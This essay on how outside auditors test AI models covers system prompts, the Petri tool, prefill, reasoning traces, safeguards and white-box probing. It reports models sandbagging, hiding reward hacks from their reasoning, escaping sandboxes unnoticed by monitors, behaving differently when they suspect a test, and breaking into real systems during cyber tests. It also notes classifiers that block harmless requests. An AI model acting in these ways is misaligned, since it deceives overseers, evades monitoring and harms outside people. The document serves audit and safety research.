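In 2025, changes to Grok's system prompt caused three unusually public failures that tests through the API, without that prompt, would probably have missed. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) recounts them. In February, users discovered an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In May, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and taxes. xAI blamed an unauthorised change and promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub. In July, Grok praised Hitler. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI traced this to an update that brought back old instructions and was live for 16 hours.

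Publishing Grok's system prompts only partly helped outsiders. Reporters could see that xAI had told Grok, days before the July posts, not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. But xAI's explanation of the posts quoted another instruction, and Willison reported in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this one was missing from the published history. He urged xAI to update the public copy automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt. xAI seems not to have done so. In about May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks the public repository, showed no changes for the previous six months.

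Anthropic has the fullest archive of published system prompts. In April 2026, Willison wrote in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* that Anthropic was the only major laboratory to publish the system prompts of its chat products.

| Developer | Published | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dated prompts for Claude.ai and the mobile apps, back to July 2024 | Tool descriptions, memory instructions and other added blocks; prompts for Claude Code and Cowork |
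| xAI | Templates for the Grok assistant and the bot on X, since May 2025 | At least one instruction that xAI blamed for the July 2025 posts |
| OpenAI, Google | No comparable archive | Outsiders rely on leaked copies |

Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, compared five published Claude system prompts with leaked versions. The published prompts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked versions 20,215. Most of the extra text was instructions for tools. A rough automatic classification labelled 34.5% of the published words as safety policy, but only 8.9% of the leaked ones. The leaked versions still contained more safety text, about 1,800 words compared with 1,100, so someone who reads only the published prompts may be missing safety instructions too.

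Nobody outside a company can confirm that a published prompt is the one in use. Leaked prompts provide a partial check. In four of the five pairs of published and leaked prompts, 76% to 94% of the published prompt's five-word sequences appeared verbatim in the leaked one, and in the fifth only 38% did. Outsiders can also ask the model about its prompt, as Willison did when he got Claude to list 23 tools with their descriptions. But a model can misreport its instructions, and some operators tell it to keep them confidential.

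Companies that won't publish their system prompts could still let auditors see them. *AISPA* (2026) proposes that independent auditors review system prompts in confidence before deployment and certify those that meet a standard. The auditor would then need to know that the product uses the approved prompt. A signed hash, like the one proposed earlier for a model's weights, could also cover the prompt.

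### Building the conversation

An auditor using an API can write the conversation history as well as the system prompt. She can delete the last three turns and try a different reply, invent an email inbox for the model to read, or start in the middle of a conversation that never took place.

Writing such scenes by hand takes a long time. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, automates this work using other models. The researcher writes a short "seed" describing what to investigate. An auditor model then plans the scene, writes the target's system prompt, plays the user, and makes up tools and the results they return. When the conversation ends, a judge model scores the transcript for traits such as deception and flattery.

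In one seed reproduced in Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the auditor model must play a user at the start of a manic episode and see whether the target will support destructive plans. If the target declines or is lukewarm, the auditor must rewind and try again. Each rewind opens a new branch, so the auditor can explore many versions of the same conversation from one seed.

To do all this, Petri needs permission to set the system prompt, to define tools and supply their results, and to rewrite the conversation history. It can also use prefill but doesn't require it. Paid APIs commonly grant the three required permissions, while a chat product at most lets users edit their own messages. Some providers are narrowing these permissions. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 rejects requests that change earlier turns but still include the model's reasoning from after those turns.

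In its first trial, Petri tested 14 models with 111 seed instructions. On a scale from 0 to 1 for misaligned behaviour, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 scored lowest, at about 0.15, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were among the highest, at over 0.4. Petri now has more than 170 seeds. Meridian Labs runs it with a team from UK AISI, which makes it more independent of Anthropic, the developer of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

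To test for whistleblowing in the trial, Anthropic placed models as agents in fictional companies, gave them routine work, and hid evidence of wrongdoing among the documents. Several models tried to report it to outsiders. To find out why, the researchers removed one element of the scenario at a time. Removing the prompt's permission to act freely usually reduced whistleblowing the most. GPT-5's whistleblowing score fell from about 0.25 to under 0.05. An outside auditor could not have run this comparison without control of the system prompt.

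Petri's scores don't measure how often users will see a behaviour. If a target model complies on 10% of attempts and the auditor model rewinds after every refusal, the auditor has an 88% chance of succeeding within 20 attempts. The scores also depend on the judge. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) gave one judge model 12 differently worded instructions and found that the measured rate of harmful replies from DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Petri is more useful for finding transcripts that a person should read than for ranking models whose scores are close.

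### What prefill adds

Prefill lets an auditor write the start of a model's reply and so skip the point where the model either answers or refuses. Suppose a model with a secret word has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a reply with "The word is", after which it gives the right word 90% of the time. Without prefill, an auditor needs about 33,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing the full sentence with the right word. If she writes "The word is" herself, she will probably get the right word within one or two replies.

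In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained models to act on a piece of knowledge, such as the user's gender, while denying that they had it. Prefill, in which the auditor writes the start of the model's reply, was the most effective way to uncover this knowledge in most of their settings, even compared with methods that examine the model's activations.

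Changing the system prompt is a weaker way to uncover what a model conceals. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team tried to detect which models had learned to underperform on purpose. A prompt calling the model helpful, harmless and honest raised one such model's score on a science test by 10%, but the result didn't consistently replicate. The team found only after the timed exercise that the same prompt reliably restored another model's coding ability and did not affect the original, unaltered model.

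When an auditor writes the start of a model's answer, she needs a control, because a model with no secret will also complete "The word is" with some word. She can try many different openings and check whether the model keeps giving the same answer. Incriminating openings need particular care. If she starts a reply with "I plan to deceive the user by" and the model finishes the sentence, she has learned only that it can continue a text. A prefilled reply can reveal what a model knows, but it's poor evidence of what the model would have chosen to do.

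### Are invented conversations realistic?

Petri tests models in fictional scenarios, and a model may notice that they are fictional. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would with real users, so a test that finds no problems is weak evidence that none exist. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often speculated about whether it was being tested, which complicates comparisons with other models.

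Fiction can also make a model look worse. In the whistleblowing tests, some models tried to report companies for dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggests that they were following the pattern of a story more than trying to prevent harm. An invented scene in which a model misbehaves shows that the behaviour is possible, and a developer can investigate it, but it doesn't show how often the behaviour would happen in real use.

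Replaying real conversations makes a model less likely to notice that it is being tested, because everything before its reply is genuine. The tester takes a transcript from actual use, cuts it off just before one of the assistant's replies, and has the model under test write that reply. The interface only has to accept a system prompt and an edited history.

Replaying transcripts works less well for agents. If the model opens a different file from the one in the transcript, the transcript has no result to return, so someone has to invent one. Transcripts are also hard for outsiders to get. The developer has millions, but privacy limits what it can share, so outsiders mostly depend on conversations that users have donated.

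Petri's developers have tried to make its invented scenes more lifelike with an add-on called Dish, which runs the tests with a model's real system prompt and the software that surrounds it in deployment. A developer can do this immediately with its own products, but outside auditors first have to obtain the prompt and the software. For most commercial products, they need the company's help to get either.

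## Do auditors need the raw reasoning and the unfiltered model?

An auditor who controls the system prompt and the conversation history may still see only part of what a reasoning model writes. By default, Anthropic omits Claude Opus 5's reasoning trace from the response. The customer receives an empty field with a signature and must send both back unchanged when the model is using tools. Anthropic provides a readable summary on request. OpenAI also withholds the full trace. Most other providers return it, but Anthropic and OpenAI sell some of the most capable models.

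Auditors have few ways around this. Opus 5 lets a customer switch reasoning off at all but the two highest effort settings, which puts everything the model writes into the reply. But she is then testing a model that works differently from the one most customers use. Fable 5.2 always reasons, and asking it to write out its reasoning in the reply may fail too, because Anthropic lists "reasoning_extraction" among the grounds for declining a request. (The rule presumably guards against distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the text.)

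### What traces have revealed

When a model fails a task, its reply often doesn't show whether it lacked the skill, declined without saying so, or underperformed on purpose (sandbagging). Charnock and colleagues, citing a 2025 evaluation by METR, argue that reading the model's reasoning helps distinguish inability from refusal or apparent underperformance. Much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading reasoning traces, according to IAPS's policy briefing *Evaluation Awareness*.

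Traces also help explain misconduct. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated the agents' reasoning as well as their actions, and concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test calculated scores, not stealing the answers. Server logs could have shown the break-in but probably not the motive. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, METR's Rein (2026) writes that current models are still relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers, and that recent incidents left a lot of evidence in traces and logs.

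Apollo Research studies scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, by its chief executive, Hobbhahn (2025), reported that models under test reasoned about what the grader wanted and searched for files with names such as grader.py. A log of the models' actions would include the file searches but not the reasoning about the grader. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence, including that it would detect any reasoning by a model about subverting the developer's control. An external auditor can't check that claim without seeing the model's reasoning.

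Monitors that see only a model's actions are becoming less reliable, as UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures. In one experiment, models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits their access. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of all runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complicated steps. It never read the models' reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the other escapes a monitor that did would have caught.

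### Models that suspect a test

In another of UK AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of its own conduct. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought (the trace).

Suppose an auditor sees no misconduct in 1,000 runs. Without the reasoning traces, she would use the rule of three to put the upper bound on the misconduct rate at 0.3%. If the traces show that in 960 of those runs the model considered whether it was being tested, only the other 40 resemble ordinary use in this respect, and the upper bound for them is about 7%. Even that may be too low, because a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

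There is evidence that suspecting a test often changes what a model does, though it doesn't have to. Hobbhahn reported that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of the test, and decreased when they added it. Anthropic's reviewers, using tools that read the model's internal state, judged that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company offers little or no estimate of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. The direction and size of the change matter more to an auditor than the percentage, because a model that becomes more cautious in tests will look safer than it is.

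An auditor who can only query a model can best keep it from suspecting a test by making the test more realistic. UK AISI built a tool on top of Petri that imitates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. With this tool, models considered that they might be in a test much less often than with Petri alone. An auditor who can't read the model's reasoning can't directly check whether added realism has had this effect.

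### How far to trust a trace

Researchers call a trace faithful if it includes the real cause of the answer. An auditor who can read traces can test this by adding a hint to the prompt. Suppose she asks 200 questions twice, the second time with a hint that suggests a wrong answer. The model switches to the suggested answer on 80 questions, but the hint appears in only 20 of those traces. If few answers change when she repeats the questions without the hint, then about three quarters of the traces for the switched answers leave out the real cause.

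Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, includes measurements of a similar failure in reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting the grading instead of doing the task. In a small experimental run where training put direct pressure on the model's written thoughts, the share of reward hacks it left unmentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% at the end. Signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%, while words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the start.

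These numbers could lead an auditor to mistake a rise in hacking for a fall. Suppose hacking rose from 10% of solutions to 12.6%, an increase of 26%. An auditor who counted only the hacks stated explicitly in the model's reasoning would have found a fall from 8.9% to 8.0%. She therefore needs to know whether the developer trained on the reasoning, which only the developer can tell her.

A trace can also contain an invalid justification for harmful behaviour. In July 2026, during a UK AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (one that reaches its victims through software they rely on) against real people unconnected to the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were part of the simulation. It also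 often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper reports similar results in other companies' models, and advises evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even if the trace indicates that the model believed nothing was real.

Models can do some reasoning without writing it down. UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any steps, could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models it had tested before was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute hasn't measured how often they leave content out without being told to. In the technical report behind these findings, *Evidence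 & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected.

The trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text better also reason better without writing. It also found that reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on model-generated text can increase a model's control over what it writes in the trace. In other work, OpenAI found that its agents write much less reasoning once they know a monitor is watching. But when GPT-6 Astra agents tried to tamper with records of their own activity, their reasoning stayed transparent, and METR found no evidence of successful tampering with the reasoning itself.

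For now, traces are much better evidence that a model misbehaved than that it didn't. A trace that describes a plan to cheat is strong evidence against the model if it then cheats, but the absence of such a plan is only weak evidence that the model behaved well, and that evidence gets weaker with each generation of models. Auditors should read traces together with records of what the model did, as the investigators of this year's incidents have done.

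### Would summaries be enough?

A summary is often adequate for following how a model approached a problem, but it is a poor basis for counting how often something happens. Suppose a model remarks in 20% of its traces that it may be in a test, and summaries preserve a quarter of these remarks. The auditor would find them in 5% of the summaries and couldn't work back to 20% without knowing the share preserved. If the provider changed how it writes summaries, the figure could double or halve with no change in the model. The most revealing remarks may also be the easiest to lose, because a single sentence about the grader adds little to the gist of a 10,000-word trace.

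A developer could reduce the uncertainty without releasing traces in bulk by letting an auditor read the raw text behind a random sample of summaries and estimate what share of the relevant remarks the summaries keep. With 400 pairs of traces and summaries in which the trace contains such a remark, she could estimate that share to within 5 percentage points. She could then correct the rates she measures through the ordinary interface, at least until the developer changes the summariser. This wouldn't be enough for investigating an incident, where the exact wording of one trace may be needed to tell whether the model's action was a mistake or deliberate.

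### What filters do to a test

A classifier on the prompt, the model's own refusal training or a classifier on the reply can each stop a harmful request. If a is the share of requests that the first classifier blocks, r the share of the rest that the model refuses, k the chance that a willing model succeeds at the task, and o the share of successful replies that the second classifier blocks, then the chance of obtaining harmful help is

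P = (1 − a)(1 − r) · k · (1 − o)

With a = 0.95, r = 0.9, k = 0.8 and o = 0.8, P is 0.0008. An auditor who made 1,000 attempts would have a 45% chance of seeing no successes, though the model can do the task four times out of five. For a much weaker model with k = 0.2, that chance would be 82%. An auditor testing through the filters could barely tell the two models apart. The difference would matter as soon as somebody found a wording that got past all the safeguards.

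Rerouting is a further complication because the reply may come from another model with its own value of k. According to Anthropic, a fallback model that takes over from Fable 5.2 doesn't receive the reasoning Fable 5.2 has done so far. In a long task, it has to continue from the visible text alone, so its results may be worse than if it had handled the whole task.

A provider can switch off classifiers without changing the model, but refusals are trained into its weights. In UK AISI's sandbox experiment, a version of Mythos 5.2 with the safeguards off still refused in 64% of runs. To learn what a model could do if it didn't refuse, an auditor needs a helpful-only version, which the developer produces without the training that teaches a model to avoid harm. The raw reasoning can show that a model refused rather than failed, but not how well it would have done if it had tried.

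A helpful-only version is less suitable for testing disposition. Its weights differ from the released model's, so it may be more or less likely to deceive or cause harm. Auditors should use the released model's weights for these tests.

Customers with special access may still get a filtered model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.1 has "more permissive safeguards" than Fable 5.1 in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, which implies that some safeguards remain. An auditor who receives such a version should ask which filters are still running.

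### A test with the safeguards off

UK AISI's test of OpenAI's models on a simulated company network shows what auditors can learn with this access. The network, called Zero Energy, has stronger security than the institute's earlier ones and no planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that both models broke in on every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra made 12 attempts without human help. The quickest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

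Twelve successes in 12 attempts imply a success rate of at least 78% at 95% confidence, so even this small number of runs is convincing. With the safeguards on, classifiers might have stopped all three models early, and the jump in ability since GPT-5.6 Sol could have gone unnoticed.

The result is limited because no security team was defending the network and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. UK AISI also notes that the results don't reflect performance with safeguards engaged, as they are in public use, so a criminal with an ordinary account might make no progress. To find out, an auditor would have to repeat the test through the public product and try to get around its filters.

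### Which audits need both

To measure how much the safeguards contribute, an auditor needs to test the model both with and without them. Suppose two products each complete 2% of a set of harmful tasks. If the first model completes 70% with its safeguards off, they prevent about 97% of the harmful tasks it could otherwise complete. If the second completes only 4%, its safeguards prevent just half, and the product is fairly safe mainly because the model is weak. The second company would need much better safeguards before it released a stronger model. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers who report results only with safeguards applied can make a system look less dangerous than it would be if users got around the safeguards.

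For the same reason, auditors need both the filtered and unfiltered versions of a model to inform decisions about its release and to check for excessive caution. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5.1's classifiers block some harmless requests. An auditor can send legitimate security or biology tasks to both versions to separate the tasks that the filters wrongly block from those that the model can't do.

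Many other audits need to test a model only with its safeguards on or only with them off. An auditor checking whether a hiring product treats applicants fairly should test it as customers use it, with the safeguards on. An auditor tracking how fast hacking ability is growing from model to model should test with the safeguards off, because changes in them would distort the trend.

### The risks, and how to contain them

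Charnock and colleagues discuss the risk that evaluators will misuse such access or leak what they learn. An evaluator could use a helpful-only model to prepare a cyberattack, or carelessly reveal which prompts defeat the classifiers.

Events in 2026 showed that testing models without safeguards can also endanger outsiders, even when the evaluators aren't bad. In the UK AISI test that led to the attempted supply-chain attack, Mythos 5 had internet access and no cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that it took actions beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In four other incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems during tests built by an evaluation partner. The partner had told the models that they had no internet access, but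 a configuration error had connected them. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), these models also ran without the usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is standard for such tests.

UK AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after its incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring of tests, and a review of test design. By October, UK AISI had resumed most of its work. A smaller auditor would need comparable protections before testing an unfiltered agent, and few university groups are likely to have them.

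Against misuse and leaks, Charnock and colleagues recommend practices from other industries:

- temporary accounts that switch off automatically and give each evaluator only the access her task needs
- audit trails that record who connected and what they did
- confidentiality agreements and personnel screening
- supervised rooms on the developer's premises for the most sensitive material

Besides verifying the organisations that want Mythos 5.2, Anthropic normally requires 30 days' data retention for both Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2.

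Logging can compromise the auditor's independence. If the developer can read her queries, it can learn her secret test questions and train the next model on them. An agreement could restrict the logs to security staff, or have a third party hold them and open them only after an incident. Someone also has to search the logs thoroughly. Anthropic's first search for security incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three. A fourth was discovered only when the company was gathering transcripts to share with METR.

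Raw reasoning carries less of this risk than a helpful-only model does, because reading a trace gives an evaluator no new power to cause harm. The developer's main worry is that a rival could train on the traces, which would require a large number of them. A supervised room where auditors can search and read traces, but not take them away, would address most of that concern. This would work for investigating a few hundred suspicious runs. For a test of 300,000 queries, auditors would need to run their own software on the traces inside the developer's systems and take out only the counts.

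## How much does deeper access improve an audit?

An auditor working inside the developer's systems could not only read traces but also record the model's activations, compute gradients or train the model further. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that rigorous audits need this white-box access, along with outside-the-box access to the developer's documents, data and test results.

Their argument begins with the fact that there are far too many possible prompts to test. Auditors have to guess which ones matter, and their findings depend on those guesses. Queries can prove that a failure exists but not that there are none, however many the auditor runs. An auditor who sees only replies also can't study the parts of a system separately, for example to tell the model's behaviour from a filter's. A developer who knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing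 the underlying flaw. And when auditors ask a model to explain a decision, the explanation often doesn't match how the model reached it.

White-box access could help with most of these problems. Gradients show an auditor which changes to a prompt push the model towards a failure, so she doesn't have to search blindly. Fine-tuning can bring back capabilities that safety training suppressed but didn't remove. Activations can provide evidence that a failure is absent. Suppose the auditor worries that a model panders to its users' politics. If no classifier can tell from the activations whether a user is liberal or conservative, the model is probably not adjusting its answers to the user's politics. This is stronger evidence than a set of test conversations in which the model doesn't appear to pander.

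Casper and colleagues surveyed methods and didn't compare audits, so their paper doesn't show how much more an auditor finds with deeper access. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) liken black-box evaluation to biology without a microscope in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, but they don't show this either. White-box access includes everything black-box access offers, so in principle it can't make an audit worse. But auditors have limited time, and interpreting activations leaves less of it for testing prompts. Since 2025, several research groups have measured what deeper access achieves in practice.

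### Trading access against queries and compute

Goyal and colleagues tested how far extra queries and computing power can make up for missing access. In their experiments, a small neural network called a probe does the auditor's job. It receives whatever the auditor can see and predicts what she wants to know, such as whether a reply is a lie. The researchers varied the number of queries, the number of parameters in the probe (a proxy for computing power) and the level of access. Access ranged from the output alone, through logits or log probabilities, to hidden layers added one at a time from the output end. They trained new probes for every combination, in 64 runs with different random choices, and scored them on examples the probes hadn't seen.

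Combinations of access type and query count that produce the same audit score form a level curve. If 1,000 queries with log probabilities score the same as 3,000 with text alone, both lie on one curve, and the auditor can substitute one for the other. More queries can't replace access to a hidden layer if no number of them reaches the score that this access gives.

| | Fairness | Manipulation | Lies |
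|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 transcripts for each model |
| Parameters in the probe | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| What helped most | Queries and compute | Access | The first hidden layer available |

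In the fairness task, the probe estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. If a hiring model outputs Yes for 60% of men and 45% of women, the gap is 0.15. With a probe of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, and deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The auditor can estimate the gap from the model's outputs alone, so her main problem is the sample size.

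In the manipulation task, the developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different one. The probe was given the query and the reported response and had to classify whether they matched. Goyal and colleagues measured its success by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen manipulated response a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUROC of 1.

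When the auditor saw only the model's predictions, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50 however many queries or parameters the probe had. Yes and No are both plausible answers to almost any query, so she could recognise a false one only if she already knew how the model would answer. Averaged over all query and probe sizes, access to the logit raised the AUROC by 0.08. Adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing and the first layer by 0.05. The first layer is closest to the input and probably keeps details of the query that later layers lose.

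An auditor who receives logits or log probabilities can easily catch a developer who cheats carelessly, but she has much less chance of catching one who expects her to look at them. In the main experiment, the developer borrowed the response from a similar query on which the model was about equally confident. When the researchers dropped the confidence condition and took the most similar query with the opposite prediction, the borrowed logits were close to zero, and the logit alone gave near-perfect detection.

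### What log probabilities added to lie detection

Of the three tasks, only lie detection used language models. Each model had to say whether a simple statement, such as "Bishkek is a city", was true. In some transcripts, the system prompt instructed the model to deceive the user, and false answers in those transcripts counted as lies. The probe received the question and the reply but not the system prompt. The table gives the largest probe's average AUROC over the four models.

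| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 1,000 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.698 | 0.829 | 0.863 |
| Text and log probabilities | 0.727 | 0.871 | 0.904 |
| The same and one hidden layer | 0.924 | 0.974 | 0.981 |
| The same and six hidden layers | 0.941 | 0.988 | 0.993 |

A probe given one hidden layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, compared with 0.90 for a probe given log probabilities and 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers. A probe given both the hidden layer and 3,000 transcripts scored 0.98. Adding the other five layers helped little. More computing power also helped little, since making the probe 25 times larger improved the score by at most 0.035.

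The first two rows matter most for an auditor limited to queries. With 3,000 transcripts, log probabilities raised the AUROC by 0.04, about a third of the gap between text alone and one hidden layer. If the probe's scores for lies and for honest replies follow bell curves of equal width, an auditor who accepts false alarms on 5% of honest replies would catch about 46% of lies with text alone, 58% with log probabilities and 90% with a hidden layer.

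The probe did slightly better with log probabilities and 1,000 transcripts (0.871) than with text alone and 3,000 transcripts (0.863), so on average, adding log probabilities helped about as much as tripling the number of transcripts. But the four models differed widely, as the results for 3,000 transcripts show.

| Model | Text | With log probabilities | With one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
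| Mistral Small 3.1 (24 billion parameters) | 0.798 | 0.883 | 0.961 |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion) | 0.925 | 0.932 | 0.984 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 0.877 | 0.915 | 0.984 |
| Qwen 2.5 (72 billion) | 0.855 | 0.884 | 0.996 |

On Mistral, access to log probabilities closed half the gap between audits using only text and audits using a hidden layer. Log probabilities added almost nothing on Gemma because the text alone was already so informative.

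A commercial interface would supply slightly different information. The researchers ran the finished replies through models whose weights they had, and summarised the log probabilities in eight numbers, including the average, the lowest value and the length of the reply. Two of the eight measure how widely the model spread its probability over all possible next tokens. An auditor who sees only the 20 most likely tokens can only approximate those two.

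### Did the probes learn to detect lies?

Goyal and colleagues also tested the trained probes on other kinds of lie, in which a model denies knowing an answer to a user who has stated a harmful purpose, gives such a user the wrong letter in a multiple-choice question, or claims a personality opposite to the one it normally describes. With all the transcripts and all the hidden layers, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the original kind of lie to 0.67 on the new ones.

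On the wrong-letter lies, log probabilities did better than hidden layers. Averaged over the three models with data, the AUROC was 0.47 with text alone, 0.63 with log probabilities and 0.57 with everything. More training transcripts made the probes with hidden layers slightly worse on new kinds of lie, while the probes limited to log probabilities improved slightly. Goyal and colleagues suggest that a hidden layer contains many details peculiar to one kind of lie, which a probe can mistake for signs of lying in general. The log-probability probes are less prone to that mistake because they use only eight summary numbers.

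The probes may also have learned to recognise the instruction to lie. The researchers acknowledge that a hidden layer could reflect this instruction, because they recorded the activations with the system prompt in place. A model that lied without being told to would have no such instruction in its prompt.

The text-only scores, however, understate what an auditor can do with queries. Every lie in the main test was a false answer about a checkable fact, and every honest reply was correct. An auditor who looked up the facts would have caught nearly all the lies from the text, whereas the text-only probe received only a compressed count of the words. For the other kinds of lie, the dataset's creators worked out what each model believed by asking it the same things in a neutral setting, which an auditor with ordinary query access could also do. Access to hidden layers is probably most valuable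 when neither check is possible, for example when a model describes its own intentions.

All three tasks differ considerably from an audit of a frontier model. Two used synthetic classifiers with five input features and fewer than 60 neurons, and none used a closed frontier model. The fairness result should carry over to frontier models best, because it follows from the definition of the gap. The gains in the other two tasks could be much larger or smaller on a current reasoning model.

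### Searching for planted behaviour

The probes were built to detect a known behaviour, but auditors often don't know what to look for. In an auditing game, one group plants a behaviour in a model and others try to identify it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit its reward system and conceal that it was doing so. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which had only API access, did not.

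Researchers often cite this result as evidence that deeper access improves audits, but it rests on a single team limited to API access. If one of the four teams was bound to fail and access made no difference, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the API team. The successful teams also had both the weights and the training data, so the result doesn't show that they needed both.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent in place of human teams, which let them repeat each audit many times. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or through documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, which gave 56 models, one for each combination. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated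 each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It ended every investigation with ten guesses at the planted behaviour, and the investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
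| Prefill, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Results of Petri's standard tests | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering (needs activations) | 22.3% |

In text completion, the agent sends plain text with no markers for user or assistant, and the model continues it. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. User sampling exposed a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, a behavior that none of the white-box tools helped to find. The model invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the model treated such users. The agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of this model and 14 of 16 on another.

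White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost 4 percentage points on models with the stricter training against confession. Honesty steering, which shifts the activations in a direction associated with honest answers, hurt performance the most. Steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

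The agent's limits explain part of this. When the agent audited a model that cheated on coding tests, one white-box tool correctly showed features related to programming contests, but the agent still asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. Haiku 4.5 is a small model by current standards, and a stronger agent might make better use of activations. Sheshadri and colleagues also caution that narrow, deliberately planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge in ordinary training.

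The three best tools in AuditBench don't need access to activations, but they need more than a chat window. An interface that accepts only complete messages from named speakers rules out text completion and user sampling, and some providers now refuse prefill. An auditor limited to such an interface would probably do about as well as the agent with no extra tools, which scored 35.5%. The AuditBench results therefore support giving auditors richer query-level access as much as they support the claim that auditors don't need weights.

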